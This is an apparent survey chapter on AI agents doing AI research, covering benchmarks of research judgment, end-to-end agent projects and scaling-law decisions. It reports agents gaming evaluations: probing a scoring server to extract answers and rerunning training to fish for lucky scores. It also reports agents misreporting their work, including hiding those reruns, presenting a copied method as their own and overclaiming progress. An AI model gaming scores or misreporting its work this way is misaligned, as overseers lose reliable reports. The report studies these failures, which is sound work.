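The model's overall win rate depends heavily on which decisions are chosen for the comparison. If a third of a researcher's decisions were detours and the rest were strong, and the model still won 64 percent of the time on detours and 20 percent on strong decisions, it would win about 35 percent of the time. To win half the time, it would need more than two thirds of the decisions to be detours. Real sessions also contain many ordinary decisions that belong in neither group.

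Another problem is that the judge was given the outcome of the human's step, while nobody had tried the model's. This favors the model at the detours, where the human's step was a known mistake, and the human at the strong moments, where it was a known success. The judge could also prefer suggestions that resemble what it would have written. The 20 percent result rules out a judge that always picks the model's suggestion, but not a milder bias.

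The rise from 51 to 64 percent is more informative than either figure alone because both models were tested on the same moments. It is about 17 more wins out of 129, or roughly two standard errors if we treat the two results as independent. That is reasonable evidence that newer models are better at finding an alternative when a researcher is about to go wrong. A researcher could use such a model for a second opinion, but following it every time would mean abandoning many good decisions.

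### How agents misread their own experiments

In these tests, the model makes one decision at a time or another agent does the coding. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) gave agents the whole job. It took the code from five prominent 2025 conference papers, removed each paper's new method, and asked agents to beat the older methods that remained. An agent using GPT-5 did so in 1 of 15 runs, by 11.5 percent averaged over the task's two measures, although it did worse on one of them. In that run, the agent kept track of its results and made targeted changes.

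Most runs were less disciplined. Agents often began improving a method without first reproducing the baseline result. If the new version scored badly, they couldn't tell whether the idea or the setup was at fault. They also changed several things at once, or changed the evaluation, so their results weren't comparable.

Overconfidence made these mistakes last longer. In one reinforcement learning task, an agent said its pipeline was in a "strong state" when its average return was about 17, compared with 3,395 for the baseline. In another task, Claude Code did not realize that training had crashed. It noticed that a log file had stopped updating at 12:57 and checked the file at least six times over the next eight hours. The timestamp was the same each time, but Claude Code decided that the output was probably just waiting to be written.

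The agents also committed to one approach early. Garikaparthi and colleagues examined more than 20 runs on a task about learning new categories without forgetting old ones, and every run combined the same two techniques under different names.

Agents scored lower when they had a tool for running experiments in parallel, even though it should have made exploring alternatives easier. Their average score was 13 percent of the original papers' results, compared with 39 percent in the ordinary runs. One agent started three jobs, saw empty logs, assumed the jobs had failed and canceled them all after 52 minutes.

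Better ideas alone wouldn't have solved these problems. When Garikaparthi and colleagues gave agents a general description of a paper's missing method, the agents sometimes implemented it successfully but still scored below the older methods. The study tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, so current agents probably do better.

In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied seven newer models on the same 36 tasks as DAGLoop, with three runs per task. They scored three parts of the research process from test results and logs, without an AI judge.

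| Part of the process | What earns a high score | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Solution framing | Finding a strong solution, and finding it early | 0.47–0.61 |
| Execution | Making changes that run and give correct results | 0.88–0.97 |
| Feedback control | Keeping the best result and recovering when a change makes things worse | 0.77–0.93 |

Because the three scores use different formulas, it is safer to compare kinds of task on the same score than to compare the scores with each other. The table therefore doesn't show that framing is the weakest skill. Agents had their highest execution score (0.985) and their lowest feedback control score (0.743) on model development, the kind of task closest to ordinary AI research. They could easily make a change that worked but had trouble keeping their progress.

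An agent can also score well on feedback control while attempting very few rounds. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.920, but it averaged only about 2.5 evaluated rounds per run and recovered poorly from its few setbacks.

Li and colleagues also tested whether agents learn from their own experiments. Halfway through a run, they erased an agent's memory and notes but kept its code, then compared the next version it produced with one from an agent that remembered everything. Memory helped six of the seven models on average, but it could also mislead them. Claude Opus 4.7 took a caching trick from one task and spent six rounds applying it to another where the inputs rarely repeated, so there was almost nothing to reuse.

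Simple instructions can reduce some of these weaknesses. Li and colleagues had another model revise the harness of an agent built on LongCat-2.0. The revised harness included rules to save each verified improvement, try a larger change when progress stalled, and restore the best version before finishing. The average score rose by 0.12 on the three tasks used to develop the rules and by 0.06 on other tasks of the same kind, but did not clearly improve on unrelated tasks.

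### Can models learn research judgment?

Anthropic describes two possibilities for research taste, the judgment that separates a great researcher from a competent one. More data and compute may not produce it, in which case it may need a new kind of model. Or it may be "just another AI capability" that models fail at for a while and then learn, as they learned to explain jokes.

Research judgment may be a separate skill for models because of how companies train them. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can score each attempt, but the value of a research question may not become clear for years. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) therefore used human preferences to test judgment about AI safety proposals, keeping 92 pairs on which experienced researchers tended to agree. Claude Fable 5 chose the same proposal as the researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated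 77 percent for another human researcher and 50 percent for guessing.

Models also have trouble ranking their own ideas. In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), six models read recent papers, proposed small experiments, predicted the outcomes and ranked the proposals. Another agent then attempted all 415 experiments, and AI reviewers judged 194 of them sound, valuable and new. The model's first choice from each set of five matched the reviewers' favorite 38 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for a random pick. But choosing the experiment the model had written down first worked about as well. The models' predictions were also no more accurate than those of a fresh copy of the same model that had read only the paper and the proposals.

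Kanke had no human baseline, so people might also rank such experiments badly. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people by checking proposals based on research up to 2025 against what researchers published in 2026. The models reached only 18 percent of the human level at matching ideas. They often found the right general direction but rarely the specific approach. However, this test rewards predicting what other researchers will do, so a very original idea would score badly.

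The lack of originality in models' solutions is weaker evidence that they can't produce new ideas than it may seem. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' final submissions and found none with a component that was new to the literature, but they found none among the human experts' submissions either. Li and colleagues accepted only 3 of 252 solutions as novel and found that 16 exploited shortcuts in the evaluation. However, most of their tasks rewarded good optimization and gave no credit for a new idea.

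Rapid gains on TasteVal and smaller ones on Anthropic's next-step test suggest that models can learn judgment. Researchers have also found ways to train parts of it. Lin and colleagues' proposer learned to choose better experiments from predicted results. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) collected 11,488 pairs of research ideas, each labeled with the one that did better on a benchmark, and trained small models to pick the winner. Because the labels come from real results, this training doesn't depend on human opinions about which idea sounds better.

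Anthropic adds that progress may not require much of this skill, because most advances come from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, judgment matters less, but models are no more likely to acquire it.

The two sides disagree partly because they are describing different skills. Most of the evidence of rapid improvement comes from choosing experiments toward a fixed goal, while much of the evidence of weakness comes from choosing what to study. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found the same split in political economy, where the newest models designed better studies than those in a leading scholar's published work but mostly failed to pick better questions. Anthropic also judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 was still well below its human researchers and engineers in AI research and development.

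Models' ability to choose research questions may also improve more slowly because it is harder to train. A company can run thousands of small experiments to teach a model which changes lower the loss. It has far fewer examples of research programs that ran long enough to show whether their original question was good, and it rarely knows what would have happened if its researchers had chosen a different question.

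## Research projects carried out by AI from start to finish

Besides choosing good experiments, an agent running a whole project has to decide when to give up on an approach, how to use several days of computing time, and when the evidence is good enough to report. In 2026, three groups each gave agents a research question and left almost everything else to them. The agents did far better than human researchers on one question and failed on the others.

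### Training a strong model with a weak model's labels

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes the successful project, which Anthropic published in April 2026. The project addresses a problem in AI safety. People correct a model's mistakes during training, which will become difficult if the model knows more than they do. Researchers study this with two language models. A weak one labels the training data, making many mistakes, and a strong one learns from those labels. Researchers try to get the strong model to do as well as it would have with correct labels.

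The score is the "performance gap recovered":

gap recovered = (result − weak model's result) / (result with correct labels − weak model's result)

Suppose the weak model is right 60 percent of the time, and the strong model would be right 80 percent of the time if trained on correct labels. A method that gets the strong model to 75 percent recovers 0.75 of the gap.

Both models came from Alibaba's Qwen family, one with 0.5 billion parameters and the other with 4 billion. On the main task, they judged which of two chatbot answers was better. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best method recovered 0.23 of the gap.

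Anthropic then ran nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents in parallel. Each worked on its own isolated computer, where it came up with ideas, wrote code and trained models. The agents shared their findings on a forum and sent their predictions to a separate server, which held the correct answers and returned a score. After five days and 800 agent-hours, they had recovered 0.97 of the gap. Anthropic puts the cost at about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

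Many successful methods were simple. One trained the strong model first on the half of the examples where the weak model was most confident, then on all of them, and recovered 0.68. Another recovered 0.75 by keeping only half the examples, favoring those whose labels matched those of similar examples. Some directions worked even though the researchers had expected them to fail.

People still chose the problem and how to score the results, and they gave each agent a different starting direction. When Anthropic left out the starting directions, the agents soon converged on a few approaches, improved more slowly and finished with a lower score. But in earlier trials, agents did worse with more detailed guidance that made them follow a fixed sequence of planning, coding and testing.

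The comparison with people is uneven because two people working eight-hour days for a week put in about 112 hours, while the agents worked for 800. The people also tuned existing methods instead of inventing new ones. A human team with more time and more freedom would probably have beaten 0.23.

The agents could also submit as many predictions as they liked. Each question had only two possible answers, so an agent could change one answer, leave the rest alone and see whether the score went up. Agents did this to extract the correct answers to the five questions they were least sure about. They also trained models with many random seeds and kept the ones that happened to score highest. Limiting submissions didn't solve the problem, because the agents rationed them.

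A better test is whether the methods work on data the agents hadn't used in their search. Wen and colleagues applied two of them to math and coding problems, adjusting the settings but not the methods. Import AI (2026) quotes Anthropic's results for the best method, which recovered 0.94 of the gap on math and 0.47 on coding. Even the coding result was twice the human baseline. The other method worked on math problems but failed on coding problems because it relied on the strong model's own guesses, which were much worse on coding.

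Anthropic also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using the company's production training system. The method had recovered 0.78 on the small models, where another had reached 0.97. On Sonnet 4 it improved the result by half a point, which is within the noise. The method uses the strong model's own preferences to correct the weak model's labels, and on the production data these preferences were too slight to help. Wen and colleagues suspect they asked for the preferences in the wrong way, since they tried only single-letter answers. So far there is no evidence that the agents' methods work on large models, though one failed attempt doesn't show that they can't.

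### Unpublished papers as a test

Most research questions don't come with a score, so earlier tests of open-ended research sent AI-written papers to blind peer review. One of three papers by the AI Scientist-v2 system passed at a 2025 workshop. But a developer can submit many papers and report only the successes, and reviewers often disagree. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, twice had two committees review the same papers. The results imply that a second committee would reject about half of the papers that the first one accepts.

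Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used what they call shadow evaluations. They gave an agent the main question of a good paper that wasn't public yet, then had the paper's authors review the agent's work as they would a conference submission. The agent couldn't look up the answer, and the reviewers had spent months on the question.

They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS. One was about whether changes to a language model's weights can control its personality traits separately, as if each trait were a coordinate. The other was about models that make predictions from tables of data, such as medical records. Its goal was to build a detector that could warn, before anyone knew the correct answers, that such a model had become less accurate on new data.

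Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had internet access, GPU credits and $3,000 for model use. It had six days, including a one-day extension. People stepped in to grant the extension, fix a software bug and ask for a more readable rewrite.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical fault they encountered, including repeated crashes on four rented GPU servers. This was better than expected, as 9 of 11 collaborators had predicted before the experiment that an agent would get stuck in a loop of errors. The reviewers found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

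They still rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute gave the personality paper a 2, and Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto gave the detector paper a 1.

Africa's main objections were about the choice of experiments. The agent seemed to have picked its five traits (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical) by hand, and its results didn't hold when it expanded the set to ten. It measured each trait by counting words from a list, after training the model on text likely to contain those words, so a high count might show only that the model had picked up the vocabulary. According to the paper, the approach also worked no better than an existing one when both had the same capacity, so Africa couldn't see what it was useful for.

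The agent tried a few signals from inside the prediction model, found that none worked well, and concluded that no such signal could. Nguyen called this reasoning "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". The agent then offered a different detector, which Nguyen found to be essentially a copy of earlier work. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the detector scored 0.76 on artificial changes to the data and only 0.60 on real ones.

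According to the logs, each agent started with its most ambitious idea, tested it on small or artificial data, and dropped it when the result was poor. The detector agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours. Instead of starting over with the roughly 110 hours it had left, it wrote a paper arguing that the task was impossible. The other agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five.

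AI reviewers repeatedly told the agents that their drafts weren't good enough, and raised many of the same problems as Africa and Nguyen. But the AI reviewers listed serious flaws next to trivial ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

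Bias probably doesn't explain the rejections, because the reviewers' objections are specific and AI reviewers raised many of them too. But the reviewers may still have been biased. They knew an AI had written the papers, had their own preferred answers, and are coauthors of the study. Members of the core team have also publicly doubted that recursive self-improvement will soon lead to runaway superintelligence.

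The small sample is a more serious limitation. Agents that could write an acceptable paper one time in three would still fail twice in a row 44 percent of the time. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own Codex software, to check whether their setup was to blame. This agent found a dataset with real changes in it, which was an improvement. But it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas. It had little left to test the best one properly, and it didn't produce anything new either.

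### Reinventing a training method

Epoch AI's InnovationEval test has a score but requires a new idea. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the test, which gave each agent 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a technique for the training that follows pretraining. The technique had to beat a strong existing method. Epoch AI then compared the gain with that of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the SDPO paper and had no internet access.

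On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain, but its method made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared results at similar training times and excluded improvements that came from breaking the rules, the figure fell to 15 percent. Even that seems to have come from methods Sol already knew. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance. Fable 5 may have been at a disadvantage, since Kirgis and colleagues note that Anthropic deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research, but it led Prime Intellect's speedrun despite those limits.

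SDPO is also a demanding standard because it is a published success, and human researchers rarely publish the many ideas that fail. A typical researcher with 3,000 GPU-hours might not have matched it either.

Both agents made their results look better than they were. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored well by chance. Their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the scores, and Fable 5 wrote that it was doing it "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing in its final write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. Both described their methods at length without making clear that the methods were borrowed, had little effect, or both.

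This reduces the value of the work even when the experiments are sound, because a person has to check everything. It also seems to be common. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) reports that none of the 135 AI-generated papers the researchers examined met all the criteria that scientists had set. The agents in the shadow evaluations behaved better. They abandoned attractive claims that the evidence contradicted, and the main agents caught five false results from their subagents. One possible reason is that they had no metric to raise, while the agents in the other two projects did.

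By the time Epoch AI finished its report, newer models were available. It tested GPT-6 Astra, which got the highest score, and Claude Fable 5.1, but both had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra searched the starting code for "SDPO" and built its method on a partial copy of SDPO, without saying so in its write-up. We therefore can't tell from its higher score whether it is better than Sol at inventing methods.

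The newer models' results still show how well models can implement a method they already know. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several bad results, and neither newer model matched the original paper. Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch AI gave it the paper's text. Poor execution, as well as a lack of ideas, may therefore explain some of Sol's and Fable 5's failure. These results also complicate the finding that agents can already do the engineering, because getting code to run for six days is easier than getting a delicate training method to perform as well as it should.

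### Why one project succeeded

Anthropic's 97 percent is a share of the largest possible gain, while Epoch AI's 15 percent is a share of what a human method gained, so the two figures aren't comparable. By Epoch AI's measure, the agents in Anthropic's project achieved about 420 percent of the human gain (0.97 / 0.23). The difference is still very large, and several features of the projects help explain it.

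| | Weak-to-strong project | Shadow evaluations | Epoch AI's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback during the work | A score for every submission | Written reviews by AI | Scores from the agent's own training runs |
| Best possible result | Known | Unknown | Unknown |
| Starting point | Methods recovering at most 0.23 of the gap | An open question | A strong existing method |
| Human work for comparison | Two people for seven days | Months of work on a paper | A published invention |

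A fixed score helps, as it did in the search loops, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Epoch AI's agents had scores too.

Knowing the ceiling probably helped as well. When the agents got a result of 0.23, they knew the strong model could do much better, so it made sense to keep looking. Prime Intellect gave its speedrun agents a similar advantage by telling them that a better method existed. The agent working on the detector had no such assurance, so when its first attempts failed, it couldn't tell whether its approach was bad or the task was impossible. It concluded that the task was impossible, which was the more convenient explanation.

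Anthropic's agents also had more room to search. Each training run took less than two hours, the existing methods left most of the gap open, and nine agents started in different places. Under those conditions, many mediocre ideas can be more useful than one carefully chosen idea. Wen and colleagues question whether such problems need research taste or just diversity. In Epoch AI's test, by contrast, people had already made the easier improvements to the starting method.

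These explanations are plausible but untested, because the projects also differed in their models, budgets and software. A test would give the same question to the same agents with and without a score. Jaffe and Sherburn's four tasks with a hidden scoring method came closest, but they were too few to be conclusive.

How much these results matter for AI progress depends on how much AI research resembles Anthropic's project. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, expect agents to speed up narrow work, such as making models more efficient, but doubt that this will lead to broad recursive self-improvement. Wen and colleagues are more optimistic. They think agents can already do research on problems with a measurable outcome, and that the main difficulty is now finding measures that agents can improve without exploiting them. Their own experience shows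 this is hard, since none of them had predicted how their agents would cheat.

### Small samples and outdated models

The three tests cover one problem, two papers and one training method. Larger studies have since found broadly similar results. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reports that five models fell short of the target on a benchmark of 25 machine-learning research challenges. Agents have 12 hours and must design their own experiments and measures.

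Maier (2026), in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, describes a much bigger experiment, in which 936 agents run by 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies over twelve weeks and reviewed each other's work. The agents checked results reliably when they ran the code, but they had few new ideas. In the first laboratory, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication.

Companies keep replacing the models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) appeared on July 9. When Epoch AI wrote up its results for GPT-5.6 Sol three months later, GPT-6 Astra was already out. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports scores of 162 for Sol, 164 for Fable 5.1 and 166 for GPT-6 Astra on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken the top two places.

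A higher index score doesn't guarantee that a model can do a whole project. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested these two models and four others on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the organization expects of its employees. But Owen and Bye think the models they tested did far better than models from a year earlier would have, so the failures of July and October may not last long.

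Epoch AI plans to repeat its test with more methods. Each round will need a method that the models haven't seen, and SDPO stopped meeting that requirement within one generation of models.

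## Deciding which results to scale up

One of the agents' weak-to-strong methods worked well on small models but made no measurable difference on Claude Sonnet 4. Almost every improvement that companies find could fail in the same way. Companies can do thousands of small experiments but very few full-size training runs, so someone has to predict which gains will hold in a much larger model.

A wrong prediction about what will scale can waste an expensive training run. According to Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), the technical report for a language model, the model's main pretraining run used 8,192 GPUs and 30 trillion tokens. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, has said that before committing to a run like this, "you want to be sure that you've algorithmically got the right thing" (quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*).

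### From small runs to a large one

Microsoft AI tests most changes on a "scaling ladder", a set of standard models of increasing size. These models use only some of their parameters for each token. The smallest has 365 million of these "active" parameters and the largest has 35.6 billion. If both get the same number of training tokens per active parameter, the largest takes about 9,500 times as much compute, since it has about 98 times as many active parameters and trains on about 98 times as much data.

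The procedure works roughly like this:

1. Researchers train models with the current recipe at several of the smaller sizes and fit a scaling law, L = A·C^−α + E. Here L is the loss and C is the compute. E is the irreducible loss, which more compute can't remove. A sets the size of the remaining, reducible loss, and α sets how quickly it falls.
2. They train models with the changed recipe at several sizes. For each one, they use the fitted curve to work out how much compute the current recipe would need to reach the same loss. Dividing this by the compute they actually used gives a compute multiplier.
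3. They check whether the multiplier grows, shrinks or stays the same as the models get larger, and extrapolate to full size.
4. They test the most promising candidates in a medium-sized run.
5. The changes that pass go into the recipe for the main run, and later changes have to beat this new recipe.

The result can depend on how researchers count compute. One alternative architecture had a multiplier of 1.03 when Microsoft counted arithmetic operations, but 0.82 when it counted training time on its own hardware.

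The startup Magic follows a similar routine. For each change, it trains three models across a hundredfold range of compute and keeps the change if a curve fitted to the results suggests it will help at scale. According to Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), the company trained a model at a tenth of full scale every few weeks and a full-scale one every few months.

### When the curves cross

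Suppose the baseline has a reducible loss of C^−0.050 and a variant has 0.98 × C^−0.046, where C is compute, measured in multiples of one small run. The variant's loss is 2 percent lower at C = 1, but it falls slightly more slowly as compute increases.

| Compute (C) | Baseline's reducible loss | Variant's reducible loss | Variant compared with baseline | Variant's compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
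| 1 | 1.000 | 0.980 | 2.0% better | 1.50x |
| 10 | 0.891 | 0.882 | 1.1% better | 1.25x |
| 100 | 0.794 | 0.793 | 0.2% better | 1.04x |
| 1,000 | 0.708 | 0.713 | 0.7% worse | 0.86x |
| 10,000 | 0.631 | 0.642 | 1.7% worse | 0.72x |

The curves cross near C = 156, where 0.98 × C^0.004 = 1. A researcher who tested the variant only at C = 1 would see a 1.5x multiplier. At C = 10,000, the baseline could match the variant with 72 percent of the compute, so adopting the variant would waste the other 28 percent.

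Fitting a curve helps, but small errors grow when researchers extrapolate. Suppose chance shifts each measured ratio between the two losses by about 0.5 percent. With runs at C = 1, 10 and 100, the predicted ratio at C = 10,000 will typically be off by about 1.1 percent, and the fit will rank the recipes wrongly about one time in fifteen. Without the run at C = 100, the typical error rises to 2.5 percent and the ranking is wrong about one time in four. The largest test run is therefore well worth the compute. Even these odds assume that both recipes follow their formulas exactly up to full size.

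### Gains that shrink, reverse or grow

For an earlier generation of models, Microsoft AI compared two mixtures of pretraining data, one about half code and the other with much more science, technology, engineering and math (STEM). In small runs, the STEM-heavy mixture did better on a held-out STEM test. After some intermediate-scale checks, the company trained a model with 23 billion active parameters on each mixture. About halfway through training, the model trained on the code-heavy mixture overtook the other on the same test.

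Microsoft suspects the cause was two STEM sources with many near-duplicates, which made up 11.8 percent of the STEM-heavy mixture but only 0.3 percent of the other. These sources may have been very useful to a small model but offered too little variety for a large one. When the company later chose the data for MAI-Thinking-1, it paid more attention to how each mixture scaled. The best candidate still ranked first in a check with 2.8 times as much compute.

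Magic also found that many changes that improve tiny models in nanoGPT speedruns don't improve big ones. But a gain can disappear for reasons other than a flaw in the idea. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen and Hall, 2025) compared ten optimizers. The fastest, including Muon, were 1.4 times as fast as the standard optimizer, AdamW, on models with 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion.

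*Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) found that the Muon optimizer gave a steady speedup of about 1.4x on models from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The speedup depended on how the learning rate and weight decay changed with model size. Under a less suitable rule for changing them, it fell below 1.1x for the largest model. A researcher who sees a gain fade therefore has to decide whether to drop the idea or use more compute to tune it.

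A method that does better in pretraining may not keep its lead in later stages of training. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) reports that whether Muon or AdamW is better for fine-tuning depends on the amount of pretraining data.

Other methods look worse at first. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) describes one called Hyperball, which starts slightly behind ordinary weight decay and overtakes it as the learning rate falls. Combined with Muon, it gave a 20 to 30 percent speedup over AdamW, compared with about 10 percent for Muon with weight decay, and the gap grew with longer training. An agent that stops unpromising runs early could easily discard a method like this.

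Reinforcement learning has its own version of the problem. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted an S-shaped curve, because a success rate eventually levels off:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting success rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute needed for half the total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. A method with a low ceiling can still lead early on, and the team found that some methods that did better with little compute did worse with a lot. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Changes such as the order of the training problems mainly affected how quickly the model reached the ceiling.

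The team also fitted a curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, and its predictions closely matched the results up to 100,000. But predicting the effect of doubling the compute for a single model is much easier than predicting the results of a model trained with thousands of times as much compute.

### Scale and the largest past advances

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to explain an earlier estimate that better methods made pretraining 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They tested important changes from this period on small models and found a combined gain of less than 10x. They attribute the difference to changes that improve efficiency far more at larger scales. The earlier study, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), had considered changes in scaling-law exponents and found their effect negligible.

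The largest such change was the switch from an older architecture, the LSTM, to the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. A modern transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9x to 29x as the researchers lowered the target loss. Extrapolating to the compute of a large 2023 model, they estimate that the switch alone gave an advantage of about 350x.

The second change corrected a mistake in extrapolating from small runs. In 2020, researchers concluded that a larger compute budget should go mostly into a larger model. A 2022 study found that the model and its training data should grow equally. The 2020 researchers were wrong partly because their models were so small. Following their advice required little extra compute at the sizes they had tested, but by 2023 it would have required about 3.7 times as much compute.

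Gundlach and colleagues account for a total gain of 3,360x, and these two changes provide 88 percent of it on a logarithmic scale. The 88 percent is a rough estimate, because the largest model they trained had 29 million parameters and they extrapolated beyond that size. They also didn't test improvements in data. The rise from 7.9x to 29x is firmer evidence, since it comes from their own experiments.

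*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests another explanation for the pattern. Companies may have developed methods that suit large models because they were building larger and larger models, in which case the history partly reflects which methods researchers looked for.

The transformer already did much better than the alternatives in small runs, so an automated search could have found it without any estimate of how valuable it would become. A method that makes small models worse and large ones better would be much harder to find. Gundlach and colleagues think such methods may exist.

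### Improvements that don't add up

Even if each change works at full size, a company still has to choose which ones to combine. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the gains of the individual changes and got 21.7x, but the changes together gave only 7.9x. Microsoft AI found that some datasets complement each other while others can replace each other, so the value of a dataset also depends on the rest of the mixture.

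Twenty candidate changes have 190 possible pairs and over a million possible combinations, far too many to test. Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices and then removed each one in turn while keeping the others, using 16,000 GPU-hours per run. This shows which changes no longer help when combined with the rest. But if two changes fix the same problem, removing either one alone makes no difference, and a team that drops both will bring the problem back.

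### Why the decision is hard to automate

Even an active company has few full-size runs to learn from, while a search loop can learn from hundreds of attempts. Magic lists only three new versions between early 2026 and September. Each run also combines many changes, so a good result doesn't show which predictions were right. Companies rarely train the rejected recipe at full size, so they seldom discover that they dropped a good idea. Microsoft noticed its mistake because it had trained large models on both mixtures.

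Trying more settings isn't practical. Guo, Chawla and colleagues (2026) note in *AutoLLMResearch* that a single run of a 7-billion-parameter model can take hundreds of GPU-hours, and that the best settings change with scale. They therefore trained an agent to look for trends in experiments that need less compute, using a library of results that had taken over a million GPU-hours to produce. The agent did better than the other methods they tested. It learned to extrapolate, for example, from models of up to 3 billion parameters to models of 7 billion, which is a far smaller step than going from a research experiment to a frontier model.

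Much of the knowledge needed for these decisions is also private. Companies publish some of their successful methods but few of their failures, and Toner and colleagues say the available evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases. A company could train or prompt a model with its own records, but outsiders can't easily test how well that works.

### Forecasting experiments with language models

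Models have become better at predicting results. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) found that leading models of the time did no better than chance at picking the more effective of two research ideas, unless researchers adapted them to the task.

In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked newer models to predict the effects of 288 ideas on eight small machine-learning tasks. The predictions of the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, explained about half of the variation in the results and were right 82 percent of the time about whether an idea would help or hurt. But in half of the cases the researchers had asked for changes that would make the score worse, and some of those may have been easy to recognize. All five models also underestimated large effects, which is a serious weakness when the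 aim is to find the few ideas worth a large run.

Language models rank untested changes much better when they can see past results. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) collected 2,653 experiments that had taken about 172,000 GPU-hours, and scored Claude Opus 5's rankings on a scale where 1 is perfect. Across five research setups, its average score rose from 0.51 to 0.77 when it could see earlier results from the same setup. In a separate test on pretraining, seeing results from other setups raised the average from 0.63 to 0.73.

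The model's general knowledge helped too. In one setup, a simple statistical method predicted that a variant of Muon would improve the loss by 0.018, because similar changes had helped elsewhere. Claude predicted that the variant would worsen the loss by 0.035, and it actually worsened it by 0.036. The setup already used Muon, so the usual gain wasn't available.

Wang and colleagues also compared 13 language models on one setup. With access to past results, the weakest model scored 0.64, slightly higher than the strongest model scored without them. This supports the idea that a company's archive of experiments is a major advantage. However, all the pretraining experiments used models with roughly 100 to 190 million parameters. The results show that language models can choose among small experiments, which could save a lot of compute, but not whether they can predict what will work at full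 size.

### Who makes the decision

An agent can already do much of the procedure, including launching the runs, fitting the curves and recommending a recipe. But the best recipe also depends on what the company wants. Microsoft AI ranks its data mixtures by a weighted score that gives 50 percent to coding, 17.5 percent each to STEM and math, 10 percent to general knowledge and 5 percent to other languages. Different weights could put a different mixture first, and the company can't use a scaling law to choose them.

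A lab may also hold back for safety reasons, even when the forecast is good. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release when it tightened the security of its research infrastructure in the summer of 2026. In August, it further restricted its Astra model after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in this work fell by 59 percent, and most of the freed computing power went to other models.

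OpenAI wrote in September that people, not agents, still choose its research focus and which findings to follow up, and decide when to scale up a system, pause work on it or release it. That leaves open how much they rely on agents' advice. This description would fit a manager who carefully checks the evidence before approving a run as well as one who simply accepts an agent's recommendation.

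## How much faster researchers work

Researchers who hand most of their coding and many of their experiments to agents get more done, but it is hard to say how much more. Researcher uplift is the factor by which AI tools raise a researcher's output, so an uplift of 2x is equivalent to working twice as fast without AI.

*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, gives the most exact definition of uplift. A company's AI tools provide a 4x uplift if its managers would be equally happy to keep them or to give them up and have its technical staff work four times as fast without getting tired. The staff would be faster at everything, including meetings, reading and thinking.

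Making researchers think four times as fast would help much more than hiring four times as many. For example, a researcher who has to see the result of one learning-rate experiment before designing the next gains little from three extra colleagues.

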